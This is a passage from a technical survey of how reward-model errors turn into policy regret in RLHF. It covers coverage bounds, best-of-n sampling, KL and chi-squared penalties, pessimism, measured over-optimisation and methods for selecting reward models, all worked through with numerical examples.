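Best-of-n sampling can return a response only if it is among the n draws. The chance of that is at most n times the response's probability under the reference policy, so the density ratio is at most n. The average of w² over the training data equals the average of w over the policy's own responses, so it is also at most n, and C is at most √n. (A more exact calculation gives n/√(2n − 1), or about √(n/2), when ties are broken at random.)

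| n | Chance of returning Z, which is also the value gap | Bound, √n × s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 1.0 |

A small n protects against rare errors because it rarely draws them, but it also rarely draws an excellent response. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put both effects into one bound. Their coverage coefficient is the square of the one used here. In the present notation, and leaving out constants,

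regret ≲ R × C(π\*)² × log(R/s)/n + √n × s,

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term falls with n, because matching π\* takes about C(π\*)² draws. The second is the coverage bound, and it grows with n. Apart from logarithms and constants, the best n is (C(π\*)²/s)^(2/3), which gives a regret of order (C(π\*) × s)^(2/3). If C(π\*) = 4 and s = 0.01, n is about 140 and the regret about 0.12.

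They also prove that for any method that works from the reference policy and the scores, and any C(π\*) of at least 4, there is a problem on which the method's regret is at least C(π\*) × s/4. In the same example, this bound is 0.01. Best-of-n cannot match this rate in general, because on some problems its regret is of order s^(2/3) even with the best choice of n.

If π\* never raises any response's probability by more than a modest factor, best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimal rate. Tasks with right and wrong answers meet this condition when the reference policy often succeeds. One best policy is the reference policy restricted to correct answers, which multiplies each correct answer's probability by the same factor. If the reference policy is right a quarter of the time, that factor is 4.

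### What the KL penalty changes

The earlier bound on penalised regret relied on the fact that this regret is β times a KL divergence. The proof, which works for any policy, starts from the exact solution for the true rewards, π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, a paper on predicting the results of training on new rewards, rearrange this formula to recover the reward:

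r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z.

Substituting this into the value V(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), with y drawn from π, cancels the reference policy and leaves

V(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The divergence is zero at π = π\*, so the best value is β log Z and the regret of π is β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The learned policy π̂ is proportional to π\* exp(error/β), and a few lines of algebra give

KL(π̂ ‖ π\*) = log E[exp(−(error − average error)/β)],

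where both averages run over responses from π̂. Hoeffding's lemma then gives the earlier bound on regret, (range of the errors)²/(8β). If every score is within ε of the true reward, the range is at most 2ε, so

regret ≤ ε²/(2β).

Without the penalty, the plug-in bound is 2ε. The new bound is lower whenever ε is below 4β. At β = 0.1, for example, the new bound is 0.05 instead of 0.2 when ε = 0.1, and 0.0005 instead of 0.02 when ε = 0.01.

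A similar bound uses the average error. The regret is at most 1/(2β) times the variance of the error under some policy between π\* and π̂. If rewards and scores lie between 0 and 1, a lemma in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that no such policy raises a response's probability by a factor of more than exp(1/β). Therefore

regret ≤ exp(1/β)/(2β) × s².

This bound contains s² where the coverage bound contains s. For a finite, well-specified class of reward functions, s² falls in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons, so bringing regret below a target t takes on the order of 1/t comparisons, compared with 1/t² without the penalty. According to *Greedy Sampling*, Zhao and colleagues reached this rate in 2025. In another 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues showed that a learner that keeps collecting feedback can hold total regret over T rounds to order log T, compared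 with √T in ordinary reinforcement learning. Their methods adjusted the estimated rewards up or down to allow for uncertainty. *Greedy Sampling* gets the same rates from the unadjusted estimates and extends them to preferences that no reward function explains.

The constant can matter more than the rate. For a target regret of 0.1, with a million candidate reward functions and 95% confidence as in the earlier sampling bound, the bound above requires about 10,000 comparisons at β = 0.5 and about 150 million at β = 0.1. The theorem in *Greedy Sampling* has looser constants and requires 300,000 and 13 trillion, respectively.

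### Regret against which optimum?

These faster rates are all for regret against the best penalised policy, which may have a much lower true reward than the best unpenalised policy. With the three responses A, B and C and β = 0.5, perfect scores lead to a policy with zero penalised regret but an expected true reward of 0.85, while always choosing A would give 1.0.

The identity also limits this loss. The penalised optimum has at least as high a value as a policy that always returns the best response y\*, whose penalty is β log(1/π₀(y\*)). So a policy's expected true reward falls short of r(y\*) by at most

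penalised regret + β log(1/π₀(y\*)).

If the reference policy produces the best response with probability 0.001 and β is 0.1, the second term is 0.69, no matter how many comparisons people make.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) objects to judging methods by whether they converge to the penalised optimum. It calls such convergence a "tautology" because the guarantee doesn't explain why anyone should want that optimum. With unlimited data, a developer would normally reduce β to zero, but the policy would then become deterministic, which is undesirable in a language model. The paper instead assumes a target language model that gives preferred responses higher probability, and proves that its own methods converge to that model.

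The objection is fair if the penalty is only meant to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. It is weaker if the developer values closeness to the reference policy for its own sake, for example to preserve varied and fluent writing. The alternative also assumes that people want a model to produce an answer in proportion to how strongly they prefer it, which may not be true.

### Pessimism

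The regret bound contains C(π̂), which can be huge because π̂ depends on the errors. Pessimism removes that term. The developer replaces each score with a lower estimate that is very likely to be below the true reward, and then optimises the lower estimates. In the three-bracket argument, the last bracket is now at most zero, because the policy can no longer be worth less than it appears. What remains is

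regret ≤ average of (true reward − lower estimate) over responses from π\*.

The data therefore need to cover only the best policy. A poorly covered response gets a large deduction and the policy avoids it.

Suppose every response's reward is within 1 of a standard answer's reward. Thousands of comparisons have established that response X's reward is 0.5 higher than the standard answer's. Response Y's is 0.5 lower, but people have compared Y with the standard answer only once. Y wins that comparison with probability 0.38. If it does, the maximum-likelihood estimate of Y's reward relative to the standard answer is 1, the highest allowed, so a policy that maximizes estimated reward picks Y and has a regret of 1. More comparisons of X don't reduce that 38% risk. Because one comparison gives almost no information about Y, a pessimistic method assigns Y a relative reward close to −1 and picks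 X.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved a result of this kind for rewards that are linear in known features. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true reward, but a policy trained on it can still fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data cover the right responses. This guarantee requires a valid lower estimate, which requires a well-specified model. Nobody has a comparable confidence bound for a neural reward model. Developers can train several reward models and use the lowest score, but that doesn't help with an error that all of them share.

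Huang and colleagues obtain pessimism without a confidence bound for each response, by penalising the chi-squared divergence in place of KL. Their policy maximises

average score − (β/2) × (C(π)² − 1).

The penalty works because the coverage bound limits the overestimate of any policy's value to C(π) × s, which is at most (β/2)C(π)² + s²/(2β). The penalised score is therefore a lower bound on the policy's true value, up to an additive constant. With β set to s/C(π\*), the regret is at most 2C(π\*) × s, which is within a factor of eight of the lower bound for any method.

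Under the KL penalty, a response's probability grows exponentially with its score, whereas under the chi-squared penalty it grows linearly, and responses below a threshold get zero probability. In the example with Z, at β = 0.01, the KL-penalised policy returns Z 96% of the time and the chi-squared policy returns it 1.1% of the time. The two values of β aren't on the same scale, but exponential growth makes it much easier for one overrated response to get most of the probability.

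Huang and colleagues also cite a proof that the exact KL-penalised policy can fail to achieve regret of order C(π\*) × s, whatever the β. *Greedy Sampling* finds unadjusted estimates sufficient under a KL penalty. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues' objective counts only true reward, whereas the objective in *Greedy Sampling* subtracts the penalty from the value of both policies.

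Huang and colleagues sample from the chi-squared policy without training by drawing responses from the reference policy and accepting each with a probability that depends on its score. The number of draws affects only how closely the samples match the intended policy, so drawing more doesn't increase exposure to the reward model's errors the way a larger n does in best-of-n sampling.

### Measured over-optimisation

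Over-optimisation is the point in training or sampling at which the learned score keeps rising but true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold reward with

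R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

and a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at exp(a/b). Since d is a square root, the whole gain has gone once the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

In their experiments, a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve gold reward. The penalty therefore had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both.

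Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Small models relied heavily on response length, but correcting for it did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

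Huang and colleagues measured the effect using answer correctness as the true reward. They tested Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with four reward models on school mathematics, harder mathematics, and a test of mathematics and chemistry knowledge. With n = 8,192 and the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% compared with the reference policy. With the two largest reward models, it raised accuracy by 12% and 13%, so a large n is harmful only if the reward model's scores are poor enough.

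Their chi-squared method had a higher average than best-of-n in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. They chose the best β for their method but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n, so a well-chosen n would probably have narrowed the gap. They also point out that theory predicts best-of-n does well on right-or-wrong tasks.

The newest measurements concern the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest average gold reward at any n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. The gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M 99.0% and √M 80.3%. Log M fit slightly better than √(log M)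 when the labels were noisy. With noiseless labels, the advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies.

Their theory treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It shows that no policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond the point where K matches the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the ceiling. If p is 0.001, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises it by only 17%.

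In this theory, comparisons carry no information about responses people never compared. The experiments tested the proxies on new prompts, so the gains must have come from generalisation, which the theory represents only through p. The match between the two curves therefore supports the shape of the relationship more than the theory's explanation for it. The experiments also added comparisons by adding prompts, so they don't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more varied prompts.

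### Estimating the coefficient for a language model

For best-of-n, a developer can use √n for C without estimating anything. For other policies, a developer can do a quick check by estimating the KL divergence, which is the average of log w over the policy's own responses. By Jensen's inequality, C is at least exp(KL/2). If the divergence from the reference policy is 0.05 per token over 400 tokens, it totals 20, and C is at least 22,000. The coverage bound is then useless unless the reward model's error is tiny.

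A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee a low C. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.001 to a response that the reference policy produces once in a billion times, and the two policies are otherwise nearly the same. The KL divergence is about 0.01, but C is 31.6. A developer could try to estimate C² by averaging w over the policy's responses, but a sample of 500 would miss the rare response 61% of the time, and the estimate of C would then be about 1. Tang and colleagues describe how extreme log ratios also make estimates of the KL penalty unstable, which is why developers often clip the ratios. Clipping w in the same way would make the estimate of C steadier but too low, because it would reduce the large values of w that contribute most to C.

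A theoretical upper bound on the density ratio is safe but usually too high to be useful. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, assume a uniform limit on the ratio, arguing that RLHF refines an already strong model. For rewards between −B and B, they show that the ratio is at most exp(2B/β). With B = 1, the bound is about 55 at β = 0.5 and 490 million at β = 0.1.

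Pessimism depends on the coefficient of the best policy, which is usually unknown because the best policy is unknown. An exception is tasks with automatic checks, where π\* can be taken as the reference policy restricted to correct answers. C(π\*) is then one over the square root of the reference policy's success rate on the prompt. A success rate of 25% gives a coefficient of 2, and a rate of 0.1% gives 31.6.

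Density ratios may also be the wrong thing to estimate, because they ignore similarities between responses. A reward model that has learned to recognise a wrong unit in one medical answer may recognise it in another that the reference policy would never write. *Beyond RLHF* therefore uses a generalised coefficient, which is the largest factor by which the mean squared error of any reward model in the class can grow from the compared responses to the target model's responses. This coefficient can be finite when the density ratio is infinite. For rewards that are linear in a few known features, a developer could compute it from the features alone.

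Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, argue that the usual coverage assumptions rarely hold in high dimensions. They instead assume that the features in the data gradually fill the space that matters as the data set grows. However, in their analysis the learner receives the true reward on every training prompt, so the results cover generalisation to new prompts but not the errors of a learned reward model.

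Even with a perfect estimate of C, a developer would still need s, which Tang and colleagues note is not usually observable from preference labels. A developer who can afford trustworthy ratings can avoid estimating either number by rating a sample of the trained policy's responses and comparing the average rating with the average learned score. This estimates the value gap directly, but only for that policy and only after training it.

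## Training and choosing reward models by the policies they produce

A developer could train the reward model to lower regret directly, or choose among finished reward models by the policies they produce, instead of only measuring the damage after training a policy.

SPO+, the convex bound on regret from operations research, cannot be used directly to train a reward model because computing it requires the true reward of every response. Annotators may compare only one of the 45 pairs among ten responses to a prompt, and their label doesn't record how much better the preferred response is. A developer could estimate the missing rewards with a model fitted to the comparisons, but that model has zero SPO+ loss on its own estimates, so a second model trained on them would mostly copy its errors.

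### A regret loss for partial feedback

An advertiser knows whether a user clicked on the advert that appeared, but not whether the user would have clicked on a different one. Tan and Frazier (2024), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize*, propose a loss for such problems when there are two possible actions. The data consist of a context, the action taken and the reward that followed. For each observation i, they find the observation with the other action whose context is most similar. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two observed rewards and mᵢ the difference between the two predicted rewards. Their loss, Empirical Soft Regret (ESR), is

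ESR = (1/n) × sum over i of |dᵢ| / (1 + exp(k × sign(dᵢ) × mᵢ)).

The numerator is the regret of choosing the worse action. The denominator makes the term close to |dᵢ| when the predicted difference has the wrong sign and close to zero when it has the right sign. A larger k brings the loss closer to actual regret but also makes parts of it flatter, where gradient descent can stall.

In the earlier example, response A was worth 0.2 more than response B, but model P scored A 0.05 lower. If these two were the only responses, P's actual regret would be 0.2, and its loss would be 0.124 at k = 10 and 0.199 at k = 100. Model Q scored A 1.5 higher than B, so its loss is practically zero.

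Training a reward model with squared error can lead to poor decisions even with plenty of data. Tan and Frazier point out that the best action stays the same if every reward shifts by an amount that depends only on the context. A model with limited capacity may still use that capacity to fit the shift. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt already avoid this problem, because any constant for the prompt cancels out of the Bradley–Terry loss.

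Tan and Frazier's theory assumes noiseless rewards, but their loss, ESR, also works with noisy rewards if the two contexts match. For a fixed context, the expected loss is a constant plus the mean of d times σ(−km), where d is the observed difference in reward, m is the predicted difference and k is a positive constant. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted difference has the same sign as the mean difference. Suppose again that A beats B by 1 with probability 0.6 and loses by 3 with probability 0.4. SPO+ favours A, but ESR correctly favours B, which is better by 0.6 on average.

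The guarantee applies when there are two actions and both rewards are known in every training context. As the number of observations n grows, the regret of the model that minimises ESR approaches the lowest regret of any model in the class. That lowest regret is zero only if some model in the class always chooses correctly, though Tan and Frazier describe the result in their introduction as regret going to zero. The theorem also requires k to be at least n^(1/4) log n, which is about 92 for 10,000 observations, and limits the size of the reward differences and the complexity of the class.

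Another condition, which is harder to meet, is that the share of contexts in which the predicted difference is smaller than n^(−1/4) must shrink to zero for all models in the class at once. This excludes any class containing a model that scores both actions equally everywhere, such as a neural network whose last-layer weights are zero. The theorem also does not guarantee that gradient descent finds the minimum of a non-convex loss.

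The ESR loss did better in experiments than the theory's conditions would suggest. One test used data on 747 children, some of whom had received specialist home visits, with simulated outcomes so that each child's result was known both with and without the visits. The 95% interval for average regret was 0.35 to 0.43 for ESR and 1.02 to 1.36 for a single network trained on squared error. The best competing method, which trains a separate network for each action, had an interval of 0.70 to 0.97. In a test on data from a news site that had shown articles at random, the estimated click rate was 4.11% to 4.45% with ESR and 3.72% to 4.04% with squared error.

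Tan and Frazier leave preference learning to future work. The obstacle is that binary labels don't record |dᵢ|, the size of the difference. If a developer sets every |dᵢ| to 1 and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, a pair with a true difference of Δ gets an average weight of 2σ(Δ) − 1. This weight is 0.46 for a difference of 1 and 0.99 for a difference of 5, so a mistake that causes five times as much regret gets only about twice the weight. The loss then approximates ranking error more closely than regret. Ratings or graded preferences would provide some information about these sizes, but the developer would still need a version of the loss that handles more than two responses.

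### Learning a reward through the policy

Bilevel training avoids the need for a reward for each response by judging the policy as a whole. An inner problem trains a policy on the scores, and an outer problem adjusts the scores to improve the resulting policy:

maximise F(θ\*(φ)) over φ, where θ\*(φ) is the θ that maximises L(φ, θ).

Here φ stands for the reward model's parameters and θ for the policy's. L is the objective used to train the policy, such as the average score minus the KL penalty, and F measures the quality of the trained policy.

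The difficulty is to work out how θ\* changes with φ. A program can store every step of the inner training and differentiate through all of them, but this takes a lot of memory. Implicit differentiation uses only the end point. At the inner optimum, the slope of L with respect to θ is zero, and it must stay zero when φ changes slightly. Differentiating that condition gives

H × dθ\*/dφ + M = 0,

where H contains the second derivatives of L with respect to θ, and M contains the mixed derivatives with respect to θ and φ. The chain rule then gives the outer gradient:

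dF/dφ = −(∇F)ᵀ H⁻¹ M.

For a large network, H is too big to store. Conjugate gradient, an iterative method for solving linear systems, needs only products of H with vectors, and each product takes about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients. The formula assumes that the inner training has converged, but a language model trained for an epoch or two has rarely converged.

*From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to learn a reward from good examples without preference labels. The inner problem maximises a reward for generating outputs close to the real ones, plus λ times the policy's entropy. The outer objective is the log-likelihood of the real data under the trained policy.

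In a one-parameter example of this procedure, the data are normal with variance σ², the policy is normal with the same mean but variance v, and the reward is −u times the squared distance between the generated and real outputs. The inner objective depends on v through −uv + (λ/2) log v, which is largest at v = λ/(2u). The likelihood is highest when v = σ², so the best reward has u = λ/(2σ²), which penalizes distance less when the data are noisier.

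Implicit differentiation reaches the same answer step by step. The slope of the inner objective is −u + λ/(2v), and keeping it at zero requires dv/du = −2v²/λ. With λ = 1 and σ² = 0.25, starting at u = 1, the policy's variance is 0.5 and dv/du is −0.5. The log-likelihood also has a slope of −0.5 with respect to v, so its slope with respect to u is 0.25. Raising u therefore improves the fit until u reaches 2. In a similar experiment with a neural network as the policy, Benechehab and colleagues' solver converged to a value close to the theoretical optimum.

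They then used the method to predict the next state of a simulated running robot on three data sets. The table gives the range of results.

| Training method | Squared error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood directly | 4.25–5.39 | 0.47–0.73 |
| Plain squared-distance reward | 1.74–2.41 | 4.20–7.96 |
| Reward learned by bilevel training | 1.76–2.31 | 2.08–2.32 |

Lower is better in both columns. Bilevel training greatly improved the likelihood compared with the plain reward, but direct training still did much better on likelihood, which was the outer objective. The learned reward had a much lower squared error than direct training, but so did the plain reward, so most of that gain did not come from the outer problem.

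Benechehab and colleagues also report higher classification accuracy than with likelihood training, up from 79.8% to 82.0% on a credit-default data set and from 48.6% to 52.4% on poker hands. Those experiments used the formula for the best reward with an estimate of the data's covariance, so they are stronger evidence for the formula than for the bilevel solver.

### Who supplies the outer objective

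The outer objective in *From Data to Rewards* is itself a proxy. An unrestricted policy that maximises likelihood copies the distribution of the data, so on average it can do no better than the people or programs that produced the examples. The measure that matters for the robot is the return it earns when it plans with the predictions, which Benechehab and colleagues left for future work.

If a developer had the true reward for every response, it would usually be simpler to train the policy directly on that reward. Bilevel training is more useful when trustworthy judgements exist but are too scarce or slow to supply a reward at every training step. For example, experts might rate a few hundred responses from each trained policy, and the developer would use those ratings to adjust a reward model that scores millions of responses.

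Judging reward models by expert ratings of their policies makes those ratings the new proxy, but the proxy problem may be smaller. A reward model with one adjustable number has little room to exploit errors in the ratings, whereas one with billions of parameters has a lot. Even just picking the model with the best ratings exploits errors to some extent. If a developer tests 13 equally good reward models with independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's measured result will exceed its true result by about 1.7 standard errors on average. Fresh ratings of the winner's policy would remove that bias, unless raters tend to make the same mistakes.

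The outer objective must also match the downstream objective, including any penalty. With an exact KL-penalised policy, raising the score of response a slightly changes expected true reward at the rate

π(a) × [r(a) − average true reward under π] / β.

For model P at β = 0.5, the rates are 0.154 for A, −0.023 for B and −0.131 for C. An outer objective that counts only true reward would therefore lower C's score, even though P scores C correctly, and would keep spreading the scores apart until the policy almost always returned A. If the outer objective also subtracts the penalty, the rates are 0.116, −0.113 and −0.003. All three reach zero once the scores match the true rewards up to a constant.

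### Score variance and the speed of training

Choosing among existing reward models takes less compute than bilevel training, but a full training run for each candidate can still take too much. Researchers have therefore looked for properties of a reward model that predict the resulting policy better than ranking accuracy does. One is reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores on responses from the initial policy.

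Policy gradient methods train a policy by following the slope of its expected score. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, or logit, for each response, and a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Without a KL penalty, the slope with respect to the logit of y is

π(y) × [r̂(y) − average score under π].

The norm of the full gradient is at most the standard deviation of the scores. If the reward model gives all the likely responses nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero, even if the model ranks them perfectly.

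*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that when reward variance is low, the slope of expected reward starts out small and cannot steepen quickly, because the higher derivatives are also small. The time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V to a thousandth of its value therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. The result applies to the true reward as well as to the learned score.

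A second theorem compares a perfectly accurate reward model with one that ranks the best response first but may rank every other pair wrongly, which with ten responses would make its accuracy 20%. Training with the accurate model can take arbitrarily long to raise true reward by a given amount, while training with the inaccurate one takes time inversely proportional to the initial probability of a suitably good response. A third theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the initial policy, because each model may give widely spread scores to the responses of one policy but not the other.

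Part of this is due to scale, since multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies their variance by 100. Developers can correct for that by normalising the scores, but this helps much less when a model's scores vary widely across rare responses and barely differ across common ones.

In the accompanying experiments, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six normalised reward models, using a larger reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. Five were ordinary reward models trained on different mixtures of responses. They made the sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order, so it had perfect accuracy and low variance. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the initial policy's responses. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94.

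The negative figure is weak evidence about reward models in general, because it comes from only six models and the sixth was built to separate accuracy from variance. High variance also doesn't guarantee the largest gains in true reward. In another experiment, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every initial policy and produced the largest gains in learned score, but its inaccuracy kept it from producing the largest gains in true reward.

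### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues sort individual errors by their effect on policy gradient training, rather than summarising all the scores in one number as variance does.

Harmful errors include giving a bad response the top score. Giving a bad response a middling score can also do harm if the initial policy produces it more often than the best response, because training may stall there. Benign errors affect responses that score below the policy's average or that the initial policy hardly ever produces. Errors of the second kind are guaranteed to be benign only for a limited training time, because the initial probability that a response must stay below falls exponentially with that time. Beneficial errors give a low score to a mediocre response that the policy would otherwise move toward.

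One of their test problems shows how this attraction works. The best response has a true reward of 1 and an initial probability of 0.05. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is zero. The slope formula gives an initial rate of increase of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best response's logit and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the mediocre one's. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre response first.

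If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the average score falls to −0.9. The best response's logit then rises at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the mediocre one's falls at 0.05. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily long time when the best response starts with a low enough probability. Their proof treats the responses as unrelated. If learning the mediocre response also makes the best one more likely, the same error may do harm.

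The same reasoning applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for following either could lead the model to learn only the easy one. In this setting, rewarding the model only when it followed both taught it both instructions in about half the runs and neither in the rest.

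### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turn the idea of benign errors into a modified accuracy score. An ordinary accuracy test counts an example as correct if the preferred response gets a higher score than every rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if

highest rejected score < max{preferred response's score, policy's average score}.

A reward model that wrongly scores the rejected response (0.3) above the preferred one (0.2) passes the test when the policy's average score is 0.5, because training is unlikely to favour either response. The test can miss a serious mistake if the preferred response is the best one available. It also requires a few samples from the policy, so the same reward model can get different test results with different policies.

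They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward, and tested how well each kind of accuracy predicted the gain in true reward. Selection regret is the share of the best available gain that a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model. The figures below, which include rank correlations, come from their reported averages.

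| Language model | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, harm-aware | Selection regret, ordinary | Selection regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | 25.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | 0.4 | 17.7% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16.0% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3.1% | 3.1% |

With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so even a correlation of 0.4 is weak evidence. The two zeros in the last column come from the same reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, which harm-aware accuracy also ranked first for OLMo, where it was a poor choice. For Qwen3 the two measures hardly differ, probably because its responses score so low that few rejected responses fall below the average.

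Weighting each example by how likely the language model was to write the responses did not consistently help. Shang and colleagues conclude that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward for any variant of accuracy to work reliably.

The reward model internlm2-1.8b had very different effects on two policies. Of the 13 reward models, it gave OLMo the largest gain, but it lowered Llama-1B's true reward by 1.9, while the other 12 raised it by 0.3 to 0.5. A GPT model acting as judge preferred the resulting Llama-1B to the original less than 1% of the time. The reward model's ordinary accuracy was 82.8%, in the middle of the group, and its harm-aware accuracy for Llama-1B was also unremarkable at 85.0%, so a developer would not have foreseen the harm from either measure.

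### RewardBench 2's downstream tests

A reward model's accuracy is a better guide when the language model stays fixed. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

One study tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 sampling, using Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate the candidates for all of them. The correlation between benchmark score and average performance on seven sets of tasks was 0.87. A high correlation is expected because in both tests the reward model picks a good response from a short list that it had no part in producing. However, the reward models varied widely in quality, so the correlation may be less useful for choosing between two strong ones.

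Scores on the same benchmark were much less predictive of results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a policy gradient method. They averaged each trained model's scores over nine tasks; the starting model's average was 54.1. Very low benchmark scores went with worse results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all led to similar task averages, about equal to the 60.3 of a model trained with DPO on the same preference data.

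That range applies to reward models that suited the language model. Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different line of models, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tulu, or when its training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark then gave little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model.

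The levelling off does not mean the reward models were equally good. Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint over several training settings, which hides any later decline from over-optimisation. The nine tasks may also have left little room for this language model to improve. In either case, differences between the reward models could reappear in a longer run.

Shang and colleagues' data also suggest this. When they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts, relabelled with ArmoRM, the same reward model was the most accurate for all four language models. Choosing it would have lost 28%, 24%, 25% and 6% of the best gain, in the order of the table. Choosing by ordinary accuracy on the training prompts would have lost less in every case.

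### Short runs and full optimisation

Most of these results concern progress during a limited training run, whereas the regret bounds in earlier sections mainly concern a policy that fully optimises the scores. The plug-in bound of 2e + η connects the two, where e is the largest error in the scores and η is the shortfall left by incomplete training. Low reward variance and attraction to mediocre responses increase η for a given amount of training. More training can reduce η but not e.

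The two parts can favour different reward models. Suppose a policy starts with equal probabilities for A, B and C, and trains with exact gradients and no KL penalty. One reward model is P, which wrongly puts B first. The other returns one tenth of each true reward, so it ranks every response correctly but has a very low variance. The table gives the policy's expected true reward over time, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

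| Training time | Model P | One tenth of the true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Between times 10 and 100, P's policy reaches about 0.84 and then declines as it moves from A to B. A developer comparing the two reward models would choose P at time 10 but the second model at time 100. Normalising the scores would make the second model improve the policy as fast as the true rewards do, which take it to 0.88 by time 10.

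The Pythia experiments had similar results. For the first couple of epochs, training on some of the learned reward models raised true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. As training continued, those gains levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy, an advantage that comparing speed alone would not show.

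Shang and colleagues trained for two passes over the prompts, so their selection regret measures what a developer loses in a run of that length. For a longer run, developers would have to repeat the comparison at the planned length, with the planned KL penalty and the language model they plan to train. If that is impractical for every candidate, a short run can at least rule out a reward model like internlm2-1.8b, whose harm to Llama-1B was obvious after two passes.

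## What a change of objective does to a regret bound

Training a reward model can take weeks, but an operator can change the objective in a minute by penalizing length, banning some kinds of answer or giving safety more weight. An earlier bound on the errors in the model's scores usually carries over to the new objective, sometimes with an extra term. If the earlier bound covers only regret, it does not carry over, because a model with zero regret under one objective can still have large errors that only matter under another.

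### Five kinds of change

Suppose the operator keeps the reward model, adjusts its scores to the new objective and recomputes the decision. The plug-in bound limits regret to 2e, where e is the largest error in the scores. The coverage bound limits it to [C(π̂) + C(π\*)] × s, where s is the root mean squared error on the training data and each C measures how far a policy's responses depart from those data.

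| Change | Added to the plug-in bound | Effect on the coverage bound |
|---|---|---|
| A known cost | Nothing | Same s, new coefficients |
| New weights on reward components | 2 × sum of \|change in weight\| × component error | s changes in the same way, new coefficients |
| New set of responses | Twice any rise in e | Same s, new coefficients |
| New β | Nothing | Same s, new coefficients |
| New n | Twice any rise in e | Same s, coefficient of about √(n/2) |
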